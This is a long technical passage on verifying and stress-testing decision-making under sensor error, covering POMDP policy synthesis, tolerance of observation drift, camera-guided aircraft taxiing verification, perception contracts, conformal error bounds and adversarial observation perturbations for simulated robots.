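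The Tiger problem shows the difference between the second and third rows, because more listening can bring the probability of finding the treasure as close to 1 as desired, but never to exactly 1.

Designers most often ask a question from the bottom row, such as whether the collision risk can stay below 5%. These questions are undecidable even when the error rates are known exactly. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the safety version is undecidable for ordinary POMDPs with exact probabilities. They also prove that if any policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a given threshold, some finite-state controller does too. A program could therefore check controllers one by one and would eventually find a suitable one if it existed, but otherwise it would search for ever.

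### Controllers that come with a proof

Checking a finished controller is much easier than finding one, because a model checker can compute in polynomial time the probability that the controller stays safe. Chakraborty and colleagues use this difference in a tool called CPLUS. A sampling-based planner, which is fast but offers no guarantee, suggests actions for particular histories. A learning algorithm generalises these suggestions into a small controller, which a model checker tests. If the controller fails, the model checker returns a set of unsafe runs, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the controller departed from the planner's suggestions.

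In their example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot has to stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right, which takes the robot off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The second controller has four memory states. It moves right three times, then goes back and forth between two cells it can tell apart, and succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

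A controller from CPLUS always meets its specification in the model, but the tool may fail or run forever without producing one. If each move succeeded 85% of the time in reality, the controller in the example would stay safe with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61.

*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) covers several environments at once and lets the designer restrict the form of the policy. In its tool, SMPMC, a logic solver proposes part of a policy, and a model checker rejects the proposal if no completion of it could succeed. The tool can find the smallest decision tree that works in every environment, or prove that no tree of a given size does. A small tree is easier for an engineer to inspect than a table with thousands of entries.

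### Are worst-case policies too cautious?

A robust policy gives up some performance in likely conditions to do better in conditions that may never occur. In the Tiger table, waiting for a lead of four instead of three gains about 0.35 points if the accuracy is 75%, but loses about 0.97 if it is 85%. If those are the only two possibilities, waiting for four is better on average only when the lower accuracy is at least 73% likely.

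The uncertainty still matters, because an agent that opened at a lead of two would average −4.2 at 75% accuracy. But a designer could reasonably choose a lead of three, for instance by minimising the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a rule's return and the best return possible at the true accuracy. The largest regret is 0.35 for a lead of three and 0.97 for a lead of four.

The results for the spacecraft and the aircraft compare worst cases, which the robust policies were designed to improve. They do not show how much those policies lose in performance when the original estimates are right.

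Much of the excess caution arguably comes from letting the probabilities vary too freely. Galesloot and colleagues argue that models in which the environment can change completely at every step may be overly conservative, so they assume that one model is chosen at the start and stays fixed. Suilen and colleagues shrink the set of models by admitting only probabilities that add up to 1, so the policy doesn't have to guard against combinations of interval limits that are not probability distributions. More data also reduces caution by narrowing the intervals. With 1,000 test listens instead of 250, the interval for the Tiger agent's hearing accuracy would shrink to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

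Another option is to change the objective. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* lists percentile optimisation, which aims for a return that the policy will achieve with, say, 95% probability, and distributionally robust methods, which consider a set of probability distributions over models. Both require the designer to make some assumption about how likely the models are. A designer who already has a policy can also calculate how large a sensor error it tolerates, as Kraske and colleagues do.

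## How much sensor drift a finished policy can tolerate

Robust synthesis starts with a range of sensor accuracies and looks for a policy that works for all of them. But designers often already have a policy, perhaps written by hand or computed for one set of error rates, and don't know how far the sensor will drift after deployment. Ross, Izadi and colleagues, in *Sensitivity Analysis of POMDP Value Functions*, pointed out that measurements are inexact and systems change, so designers need a formal description of how much noise a model can tolerate.

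Kraske and colleagues formalise this as the policy observation robustness problem, the problem of finding how far the observation model can change before a given policy's loss might exceed the largest loss the designer will accept.

They measure the movement with a single number, δ. The nominal observation model Z₀ gives each reading a probability in each state, and a deviation of size δ lets every one of these probabilities rise or fall by up to δ, as long as they still add up to 1. If the Tiger agent nominally hears correctly 85% of the time, δ = 0.05 covers every accuracy from 80% to 90%. The answer is the largest δ for which

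V(Z₀) − V(Z′) ≤ Δ

holds for every model Z′ within δ of Z₀. Here V(Z) is the policy's expected return when the readings follow Z, and Δ is the acceptable loss. The policy stays the same throughout, so the agent goes on acting as if the sensor had its old error rates.

### From a policy to a tolerance

The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, has four steps:

1. Write the policy as a finite-state controller, such as the five-setting counter for Tiger.
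2. Combine the controller with the POMDP into a Markov chain, whose states pair a state of the world with a memory state of the controller. The policy's value follows from the chain directly.
3. For a given δ, find the worst case. At each point in the chain, shift as much probability as δ allows towards the readings that lead to the worst results.
4. Search for the largest δ whose worst case is still acceptable.

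In the second step, Kraske and colleagues split each time step of the chain in two, so that the world moves first, with its known probabilities, and the sensor reports afterwards. This prevents sensor errors from affecting where the agent goes. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and the sensor names the place correctly 80% to 90% of the time. If the chain treated moving and sensing as one event, "in A and reads A" would have a probability between 0.40 and 0.45, "in A and reads B" between 0.05 and 0.10, and likewise for B. Nature, the imagined opponent, could then choose the low figures for A and the high ones for B. The total would still be 1, but the agent would be in B 55% of the time instead of 50%, even though a sensor error cannot move it.

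The fourth step uses bisection. Every model within 0.1 of the nominal one is also within 0.2 of it, so the worst case cannot improve as δ grows. If δ = 0.5 fails, every larger value fails too, and the program tests 0.25 next. Halving the interval 24 times locates the answer to within 10⁻⁷. The program returns the lower end of the last interval, which has passed the test.

### Fixed drift and changing drift

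As with robust POMDPs, the worst case depends on whether the deviation must stay fixed or can vary with the history. For example, a rover can drive through a sandy corridor or take a detour. It can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth or small-grained and angular, but it gets stuck in the other two combinations. The reward is 1 for crossing, 0.9 for taking the detour and 0 for getting stuck. The rover checks the grain size and then the texture, each with 99% accuracy.

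Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should stay out. It enters only if it misreads exactly one of size and texture. Texture errors are therefore harmful when the rover reads the size correctly and helpful when it misreads the size. Under changing drift, the worst case is a less accurate texture sensor in the first situation and a more accurate one in the second. Under fixed drift, the sensor's accuracy must be the same in both, and the worst case is a less accurate sensor because the rover reads the size correctly much more often than not. With δ = 0.1, the policy's value falls from 0.940 to 0.847 under changing drift and to 0.852 under fixed drift. If the designer accepts a 10% loss, the policy can tolerate a δ of 0.1006 under changing drift and 0.1078 under fixed drift.

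When drift can change, a linear program can find the worst combination of errors in polynomial time, even though the error could differ for every possible history. The controller's later behaviour depends only on its memory state, and Kraske and colleagues prove that letting the error differ between two histories that lead to the same memory state does not make the worst case any worse. The linear program therefore needs only one choice of error for each pair of world state and memory state.

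Under fixed drift, the same error rate applies in several memory states, so a program can't choose the rate for each state separately. Finding the worst case is then NP-hard, and the known upper bound on the running time is exponential in the number of error rates. The tolerance under changing drift is never larger than the tolerance under fixed drift, so designers can use it as a conservative estimate.

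The search is much faster with changing drift than with fixed drift. A rock-sampling task with 6,273 states took about six minutes with changing drift and three and a half hours with fixed drift. A six-step version of Tiger with 14 states took 0.013 seconds with changing drift, but ran out of memory with fixed drift because ten of its observation probabilities affected the result together. The biggest problem solved with changing drift was a larger version of the rock-sampling task, with 16,385 states and a controller with 47 memory states. The chain had about 1.5 million states, and the search took 1,844 seconds (about half an hour).

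### Why Tiger tolerates so little

The table shows the largest deviation under changing drift that keeps the loss within each limit. In rock sampling, a rover checks rocks from a distance and collects the ones that seem valuable. In the third problem, a carer decides when to feed a baby, who may cry without being hungry.

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | Rock sampling, 5 × 5 map | Crying baby |
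|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.1413 | 0.0268 |
| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.7063 | 0.1405 |
| 45% | 0.0260 | any | 0.2622 |
| 65% | 0.0367 | any | 0.3848 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | any | 0.4980 |

Kraske and colleagues checked these figures by sampling at least 100,000 extreme deviations of each size. The worst samples came very close to the computed loss. Fixed drift caused as much loss as changing drift, so the cautious assumption that drift can change did not overstate the loss in these problems.

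In the Tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, the rule of opening a door at a lead of two is worth 19.4 when the agent hears correctly 85% of the time. It is worth 18.4 at 84.7% and only 2.9 at 80.3%. As accuracy falls from 85% to 80.3%, the chance of opening the tiger's door rises from 3.0% to 5.7% per round. Each extra percentage point lowers the reward by 1.1 points per round, about a quarter of the roughly 4 points the agent nets per round at 85% accuracy.

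The rock-sampling policy depends much less on its sensor. Even the most misleading readings reduce its value by no more than 34.8%, partly because the rover receives a reward for leaving the map whatever it has collected. The loss also grows in proportion to the deviation, as it would if the rover relied on an uncertain reading only once. The fixed-drift experiments also suggest that the policy depends little on its sensor. On maps of up to 7 × 7, with as many as 43,008 observation probabilities, only two affected the policy's value.

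Some of the contrast comes from expressing losses as percentages. Adding one point to every reward in Tiger would not change how the agent should act, but it would raise the policy's value from 19.4 to 39.4 and roughly double the deviation the policy tolerates for a 5% loss. Setting the loss limit in the task's own units, such as points or accidents, avoids this problem.

Only part of the loss comes from having an outdated policy. At 80.3% accuracy, an agent that knew about the drift would wait for a lead of three and earn about 9.5. Of the 16.5 points lost, about 9.9 are unavoidable with the worse sensor and 6.6 come from keeping the old rule. At 84.7% the old rule is still optimal, so recomputing the policy would recover nothing.

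A tolerance as small as 0.0031 is also hard to use, because measuring the agent's hearing that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 51,000 test listens. With 250 listens, the uncertainty is four to five percentage points either way, and an error of about that size is enough to lose 85% of the value. *A variance analysis for POMDP policy evaluation* (Fard, Pineau and Sun, 2008) estimates the bias and variance that probabilities measured from data introduce into a policy's calculated value.

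Relying on a sensor has a similar cost in filters, which estimate a quantity by combining a prediction with a noisy measurement. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* puts the trade-off in its title. That 2019 paper measures how much a filter's performance changes, on average, when the variance of the sensor noise changes. A simple filter corrects its prediction by a fraction K of the gap between prediction and measurement. If the prediction has an error variance of P and the measurement has one of R, the estimate's error variance is

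(1 − K)²P + K²R

With P = 1 and R = 0.25, the error is smallest at K = 0.8, where it is 0.20. At K = 0.5 it is 0.31. If the sensor degrades until R = 1, the error rises to 0.68 with K = 0.8 but only to 0.50 with K = 0.5, so the filter that was more accurate with the original sensor is now less accurate.

### Inspecting parts and testing for cancer

Tolerances can help a designer choose between policies. In one case study by Kraske and colleagues, a factory inspects parts, half of which are faulty. One policy uses a machine that is right 99% of the time, and the other uses one that is right 90.2% of the time. Both policies let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts. The second policy must be combining several measurements, because relying on a single one would let through almost 10% of faulty parts.

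The policy for the worse machine tolerates much more inaccuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that it accepts a part only after two passes in a row, so that a faulty part gets through with probability 0.098², or just under 1%. If the factory could accept a probability of 4%, the single-measurement policy would tolerate an error rate of 4%, and the two-measurement policy would tolerate 20%, since 0.2² = 0.04. The first machine's error rate could then drift up by three percentage points and the second's by about ten. In the case study, the advantage lasts until the acceptable share of wrongly accepted parts reaches about 50% of all parts. Only half the parts are faulty, so neither policy can exceed a limit above that.

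The comparison leaves out the cost of the extra robustness, because the model penalises only accepting faulty parts, not measuring parts or throwing away good ones. By this standard, a policy that rejected every part would tolerate any deviation. A factory would need to include both costs before using the result to choose a machine.

The second case is a cancer screening programme. In each step, a healthy patient has a 2% chance of developing early cancer, early cancer has a 10% chance of becoming invasive, and untreated invasive cancer has a 60% chance of killing the patient. The test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The policy waits at least four steps before testing and uses the results to decide when to treat. Each step of waiting is worth one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and the policy achieves 98.5 QALYs with the nominal test.

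The tolerance rises with the acceptable loss and reaches 1 at a loss of about 48 QALYs, so even the most misleading test leaves about 50 QALYs. Kraske and colleagues attribute this partly to the long waits and partly to a probability of only 0.0012 that untreated cancer develops and progresses to death. But that figure, 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6, is the chance of passing through all three stages in three consecutive steps. Every untreated patient in the model eventually dies of cancer. A healthy patient takes about 62 steps on average to do so, which seems a better explanation for the remaining QALYs.

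### Errors that the tolerance does not cover

A reading with zero probability in the nominal model stays impossible, however large δ is. This rule is practical because a controller usually has no response to a reading that its designer ruled out, but real sensors do produce such readings. If the nominal model of a camera doesn't include blank frames, the tolerance doesn't cover a camera that starts to return them. The rule may also make the rock-sampling policy look more tolerant than it is. In the standard version of that task, the sensor never errs when the rover is on top of the rock, so no deviation can affect a check made there.

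The computed tolerance also depends on the transition probabilities staying fixed. A rover whose wheels slip more as its camera degrades could exceed its acceptable loss well before the camera's error reaches that tolerance.

Because a single δ applies to every probability, it can represent very different relative changes. For the cancer test, δ = 0.05 would double the rate of false alarms from 5% to 10% but raise the rate of missed cancers only from 20% to 25%. The result also doesn't show which error rate is responsible for a loss in performance, so a designer can't use it to decide which part of a sensor to improve. Kraske and colleagues leave that question for future work.

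Correlated errors count as large deviations. With the echo in Tiger, a wrong first reading makes the next one wrong with probability 1 instead of 0.15. This deviation of 0.85 far exceeds a tolerance of 0.0469, even though the sensor's overall accuracy is still 85%.

### Bounds from a formula

Mathematicians have also derived general limits on the loss from a wrong model, which need no search. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, consider a policy that is optimal for an approximate model and prove bounds of the form

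loss ≤ C × (d(T, T′) + d(Z, Z′))

Each d is the largest total variation distance between the two models, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The constant C depends on the discount factor, the costs and how strongly the next state depends on the current one. One version covers a controller that updates its beliefs with the true model. Another covers a controller whose policy and belief updates both use the wrong model, as happens after undetected drift.

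Demirci and colleagues define loss differently, comparing the old policy with the best policy for the *true* model. Their loss in the Tiger example is therefore only 6.6 points, which excludes the 9.9 that any agent loses with a worse sensor. Their bounds also cover errors in the transition model and systems with continuous states, neither of which Robust Interval Search covers.

Because these bounds are so general, they can be very loose. Suppose a hidden switch keeps its setting with probability 0.6 at each step and flips otherwise. A sensor reads it correctly 85% of the time, and an agent that guesses the setting receives a penalty of 1 for each mistake. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total penalty can never exceed 20. The sharper bound for undetected drift is about 610 times the drop in accuracy, so a drop of one percentage point allows a loss of up to about 6. Beyond 3.3 points,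 the bound exceeds 20 and is useless. The actual loss is zero, because repeating the latest reading is the best policy both before and after the drift.

The proof gives no such bound for Tiger because it requires errors in the belief to fade quickly enough, and the tiger never moves while the agent listens. The relevant quantity must be below 1, but with the same discount factor and an agent that hears correctly 85% of the time, it is about 2.3.

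*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds how far a change of observation model can shift the probability that a policy's return falls below any given level. The bound does not depend on the size of the rewards. It is the sum, over all steps, of the expected distance between the two models. In a single round of Tiger with about 2.7 listens, a drift of 0.0469 could raise the chance of a disastrous return by at most 13 percentage points, and the actual increase is 2.7 points. The bound grows with every reading, so after about 21 listens it exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

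## A camera-guided aircraft on a taxiway

The calculations so far use the probability of each possible sensor reading. That works for the Tiger agent's two sounds, but a camera has too many possible readings to list. TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its input is a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels, and there are more than 10⁵²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of that size. From each picture, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

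The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. That requirement is easy to state, but it is much harder to specify what the network must do, because its input is a camera image. A proof about a collision-avoidance network can cover all distances from 2,000 to 10,000 feet, but nobody can write down the set of all pictures that a camera might take from three metres left of the line, in any light and weather. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling this range of images mathematically. Researchers therefore replace the camera, the network or both with something simpler when they verify the system, and the guarantee depends on how well the replacement matches the original.

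### Generating the pictures

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a smaller network for the same task. Its inputs are greyscale pictures of 8 × 16 pixels, taken from the wing of a simulated Cessna. Katz and colleagues replaced only the camera, with a generator, a second network that they trained on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two random numbers, which account for differences between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

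Joining the two networks gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verification programs can handle. The analysis has four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that the joined network can produce, whatever the random numbers.
3. Use these angles to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
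4. Follow the links between cells to see which starting points could lead off the runway.

The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its initial heading is not too far off. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge pointing outwards, which probably has no room to turn. From any start within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

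These guarantees cover only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of each random input from ±1 to ±0.8, because extreme values often produced odd artefacts. The proof therefore leaves out 36% of the generator's input range. To check the generator, they measured how far each training picture was from the closest picture it could produce. Most were close, but all the training pictures came from the same 200 metres of simulated runway, so the check gives little evidence about other runways. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

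The analysis also overestimates where the aircraft could be, and the overestimate can grow at every step. It may combine the worst position with the worst heading even if the two never occur together. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the overestimate by analysing several steps at once. In a test with larger cells, its two-step analysis proved that the aircraft was safe at three seconds, which neither the baseline method nor a one-step analysis could prove.

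A more basic problem is that the generator's random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting conditions a range of ±0.8 covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace them with physical quantities such as the lighting, each with a stated range. Their model reproduced unseen taxiing pictures more faithfully than the earlier generator, but they did not verify the taxiing system with it. They tested their verification procedure on emergency braking by a car. With an older generator, it settled every starting state, including the 38% that the best previous method had left open. With their own model and colour pictures, it settled over 80%. (Settling a state means either proving it safe or finding a failure.)

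### Measuring the error rates

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They ran the full-sized TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures and sorted the headings into three bands, with "straight" meaning within about 12 degrees of the centre line.

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
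|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

Overall, TaxiNet put 70% of headings in the correct band, and 62% of positions when there were five position bands. It almost never confused the two sides of the centre line. Replacing the camera and network with the tables turns the system into a Markov chain that PRISM can check, like the one Johnson and Kress-Gazit built from a robot's false-positive and false-negative rates. The size of the network no longer affects the check. Each query took less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps.

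Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard. They used a separate set of pictures to extract rules describing patterns of neuron activity in the network that had always coincided with an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When a new picture produces activity that matches one of these rules, the system discards the picture and takes another. It aborts after ten discarded pictures in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the test pictures. For those pictures, the network put 76% of headings and 66% of positions in the correct band.

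This modest gain in accuracy has a large effect. With the published rates, the modelled aircraft makes about 46 steering decisions on average before it leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and the guard raises that average to about 88. These figures don't predict how a real aircraft would perform, because the model is so coarse that one wrong turn can move the aircraft a whole band sideways. But the comparison suggests that the guard roughly halves the failure rate.

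The model treats errors in successive pictures as independent. On that assumption, ten rejections in a row have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Glare that lasts for several pictures would make both repeated rejections and long runs of similar misreadings more likely.

The rates are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to turn the number of pictures behind each rate into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. FACT could not analyse horizons longer than four steps within two hours. The intervals assume that the test pictures are representative and that conditions do not change.

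That last assumption is doubtful for TaxiNet. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet identified the heading correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones, so a single table built from both would be inaccurate for each. They instead build a separate table and Markov chain for each condition, then derive a limit on the probability of failure that holds for any sequence of bright and dark periods. Their method still requires someone to list the conditions in advance and collect pictures of each.

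### Finding the errors that matter

A misreading does no harm if it leads to the right steering command. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) therefore leave the network out of the analysis in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They assume that the network's estimates could be anything and work out which ones the controller can tolerate.

When the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and heading right, it has to turn left. The network can give nine possible estimates, combining three bands for position with three for heading. Three of these estimates make the controller turn left: "right of the line, heading right", "right of the line, heading straight" and "on the line, heading right". The network has to give one of these three, but it doesn't matter which. An industrial partner is using such conditions to help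 set requirements for the network.

The method can also produce a monitor that stops the aircraft before an unsafe command takes effect. The monitor uses the model to calculate where each command takes the aircraft from a known starting position, because the true position is not available during operation to check estimates against. In the model, this guarantees safety however badly the network performs.

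The monitor stops the aircraft often. With the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues list for the three-band version, it would do so after about 15 steering commands on average. Even with a more accurate network, it would almost certainly stop the aircraft on a long enough run. The monitor also relies on perfect actuation. Each command in the model has exactly one outcome, so the monitor loses track of the aircraft if a tyre slips. If the model were exact, the aircraft could steer by it without a camera. Allowing for several outcomes per command would make the monitor even stricter.

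A perception contract expresses the same idea for continuous positions and headings. It gives each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and has to meet two conditions:

- Correctness: whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, it keeps the system safe.
- Conformance: in the conditions that the contract covers, the network's estimate always lies in M(x).

A program can prove correctness because correctness involves only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Conformance involves the camera and the world, so researchers usually have to test it on samples. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the approach to automated landing.

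*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) constructs such contracts from data. Its examples are a simulated lane-keeping car and a robot that drives along rows of crops, not TaxiNet. For each region of states, the algorithm fits a line to the network's estimates to find its typical bias, then searches for the largest error around that line that the controller can tolerate. In some conditions over 90% of the network's estimates fell within the contract, but in others the share was much lower. Hsieh and colleagues warn that this percentage is not the probability that the system is safe, because the test pictures may not occur in the same proportions in real use.

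Fitting the bias separately is sensible because a constant error does not average out. The controller that Katz and colleagues verified sets the steering angle, in degrees, to

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated distance from the centre line in metres and θ is the estimated heading in degrees. If the heading estimate is always 8 degrees too low, the two terms cancel at p = 0.44 × 8 / 0.74, or about 4.8 metres. The aircraft would then settle into a path parallel to the centre line but 4.8 metres to one side.

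A contract can also help while the vehicle is moving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse to find the set of true states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state. They tested this on simulated cruise control with 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with real perception networks it was safe only in the 9 with clear skies and crashed or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain.

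The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the calculated set, so the proof of safety did not apply. This is hard to rule out when the sets come from data. In separate tests, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

### Keeping a margin from the edge

If a designer knows the largest possible estimation error, a barrier function can turn it into a safety margin. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 for the safe states. For an aircraft that must stay within 8 metres of the centre line on the right, the simplest choice is h = 8 − p, where p is now the true distance to the right of the line. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

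dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The aircraft can approach the edge, but it has to do so more and more slowly. With α = 0.5 per second, it may drift outwards at up to 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres from the line, 0.5 at 7 metres, and not at all at 8. (This assumes that the controller can set the sideways speed directly. An aircraft has to turn first, so its rule must also take the heading into account.)

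If the controller has only an estimate of the position, which may be wrong by up to ε, an estimate of 7.5 metres could mean that the aircraft is already off the taxiway. To allow for this error, the controller subtracts from h the largest value that h takes within a distance ε of the boundary. Here that value is ε, so the controller uses 8 − ε − p̂, where p̂ is the estimate. With ε = 1.5 metres, it treats the edge as 6.5 metres from the line. The rule for dh/dt needs its own margin, because errors also affect how quickly the estimate changes.

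*Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu, Li and Clark, 2022) uses this technique when some of the sensors may be faulty or under attack. In the simulation, two wheeled robots have to visit a series of destinations while always avoiding an obstacle and keeping the uncertainty of their position estimates below a limit. The paper's temporal logic can state the last requirement directly because its formulas refer to the estimate and its uncertainty instead of the true state. The method splits the task into stages, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and uses barrier functions for both.

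Each robot has two sensors for its horizontal position, two for its vertical position, two for its velocity and one for its orientation. An attacker falsifies one horizontal and one vertical sensor. The robot does not know which sensors are false, but it has a list of the possible combinations. For each combination, it runs a separate extended Kalman filter on the sensors outside that combination to estimate its state. It then looks for a command that is safe under all the estimates. If there is none, it takes the estimates that disagree with each other and compares them with another estimate that uses none of the disputed sensors. It discards those that differ too much from that estimate.

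The robots completed the task, but with a standard controller that relied on every sensor, they entered the obstacle and one also missed a destination. The test covered only one simulated scenario, so the proof is stronger evidence.

The proof assumes that, for every possible attack, the filter that leaves out the right sensors always stays within a fixed distance ε of the true state and roughly agrees with filters that leave out more. Under this condition, the robots complete the task with probability 1, but if the condition holds only with probability 0.99, so does the guarantee. Niu and colleagues cite a result that a suitable bound exists when the noise is small enough. But even in a simple Kalman filter, steady Gaussian noise eventually pushes the error past any fixed bound, so the guarantee is more believable for a short mission than for one that never ends.

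The method also needs spare sensors, because an aircraft whose only position sensor is a single camera would have nothing left to compare after discarding it. TaxiNet's average errors, 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees, do not provide a value for ε, because individual errors can be much larger. When the aircraft was in the leftmost of the five position bands, TaxiNet placed it in the middle band in 152 of 398 pictures. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet estimates only the offset from the centre line, not where on the airport the aircraft is, and that no earlier vision-based taxiing system estimated that absolute position with a measure of its uncertainty.

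### Error bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction is a way to get an error bound from any network without looking inside it. The designer collects n calibration pictures that played no part in training, measures the network's error on each and sorts the errors by size. For a bound that should hold with probability 1 − α (this α is unrelated to the one above), the designer takes the error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is

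(n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up. With 999 pictures and a target of 99%, this is the 990th smallest error. If the next picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the bound at most 1% of the time. The argument does not require Gaussian errors or an accurate network. A poor network simply gets a large bound.

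The 1% chance of exceeding the bound applies to one picture, but a barrier function needs a bound that holds for the whole journey. Over 100 pictures, the error could exceed the bound once on average. The designer can treat each journey as one data point and record its largest error. With 99 recorded journeys, the 95th smallest of these errors bounds the error throughout a new journey with a probability of at least 95%. The calibration journeys have to use the final controller, because steering affects what the camera sees. Adding the new margin to the controller changes the aircraft's path, so strictly speaking the designer should calibrate again.

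A change in lighting or weather can void the bound, because the guarantee covers only the average over the mix of pictures used for calibration. Suppose that 5% of the calibration pictures are dark, and that the bound fails for 20% of the dark pictures and none of the bright ones. It then fails for 1% of all pictures, as guaranteed. After sunset, when all the pictures are dark, it fails for 20%, and no amount of daytime calibration would reveal the problem.

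Separate bounds for day and night would fix this example, much as Watson and colleagues use separate error tables. The aircraft would then need a way to determine which bound applies. Nightfall can be predicted with a clock, but fog or a wet surface is harder to detect, and a system that relies on the same camera to recognise them may choose the wrong bound just when its position estimates are worst. Using the largest bound whenever the conditions are in doubt is safer, but on a narrow taxiway it may leave the aircraft no room to move.

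## Simulated robots trained on clean readings

The aircraft on the taxiway used a neural network only to estimate its position and heading, and steered with a short formula. In contrast, many robots that learn by trial and error use a single network to turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. Researchers often train these networks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that supplies the exact angle and speed of every joint.

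Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, trained three simulated robots on exact readings and then falsified the readings slightly. The robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid, which has a whole body. The error limits apply to normalised readings, which typically vary by about 1. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

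| Robot | Largest error in any reading | Exact readings | Random errors | Worst attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random errors made little difference, but errors chosen to do harm, within the same limits, cut the scores by about 80%. One reason is that random errors partly cancel out. Suppose a motor command is the sum of Walker2d's 17 readings. If every error has the maximum size and the same sign, the command changes about seven times as much as it typically does with random errors. For Humanoid's 376 readings, the ratio is about 34.

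### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues describe this situation as a state-adversarial MDP. An adversary ν replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s), from a permitted set B(s). The policy acts on the false state, but the environment's next state depends on the true one. An ordinary POMDP gives each reading a fixed probability, so it cannot represent errors chosen to do the most harm.

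Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy π is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary's actions are false readings and its reward is the agent's loss. The policy's worst-case value satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Finding the best policy is harder. An MDP has a memoryless policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state, but a state-adversarial MDP may not. Zhang and colleagues show this with a loop of three states, where the agent either stays or moves to the next state at each step. It earns 1 point for moving from the first state, or for staying in the second or third. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state look like any other.

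| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from state 1, otherwise stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first policy would earn 100 from every state if it observed the true state. To guarantee 100 from state 2, a policy must stay whatever it observes, because the adversary can make state 2 look like any other state. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where choosing the action by coin toss earns 50. No memoryless policy is therefore best from all three states. A designer who knows how likely each starting state is can still choose the policy with the highest average reward.

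Memory would help here, because an agent that remembered its last reward could stay by default and move only after a step that earned nothing. It would earn at least 99 from every state, since the adversary can falsify only the agent's observations of the state, not its rewards.

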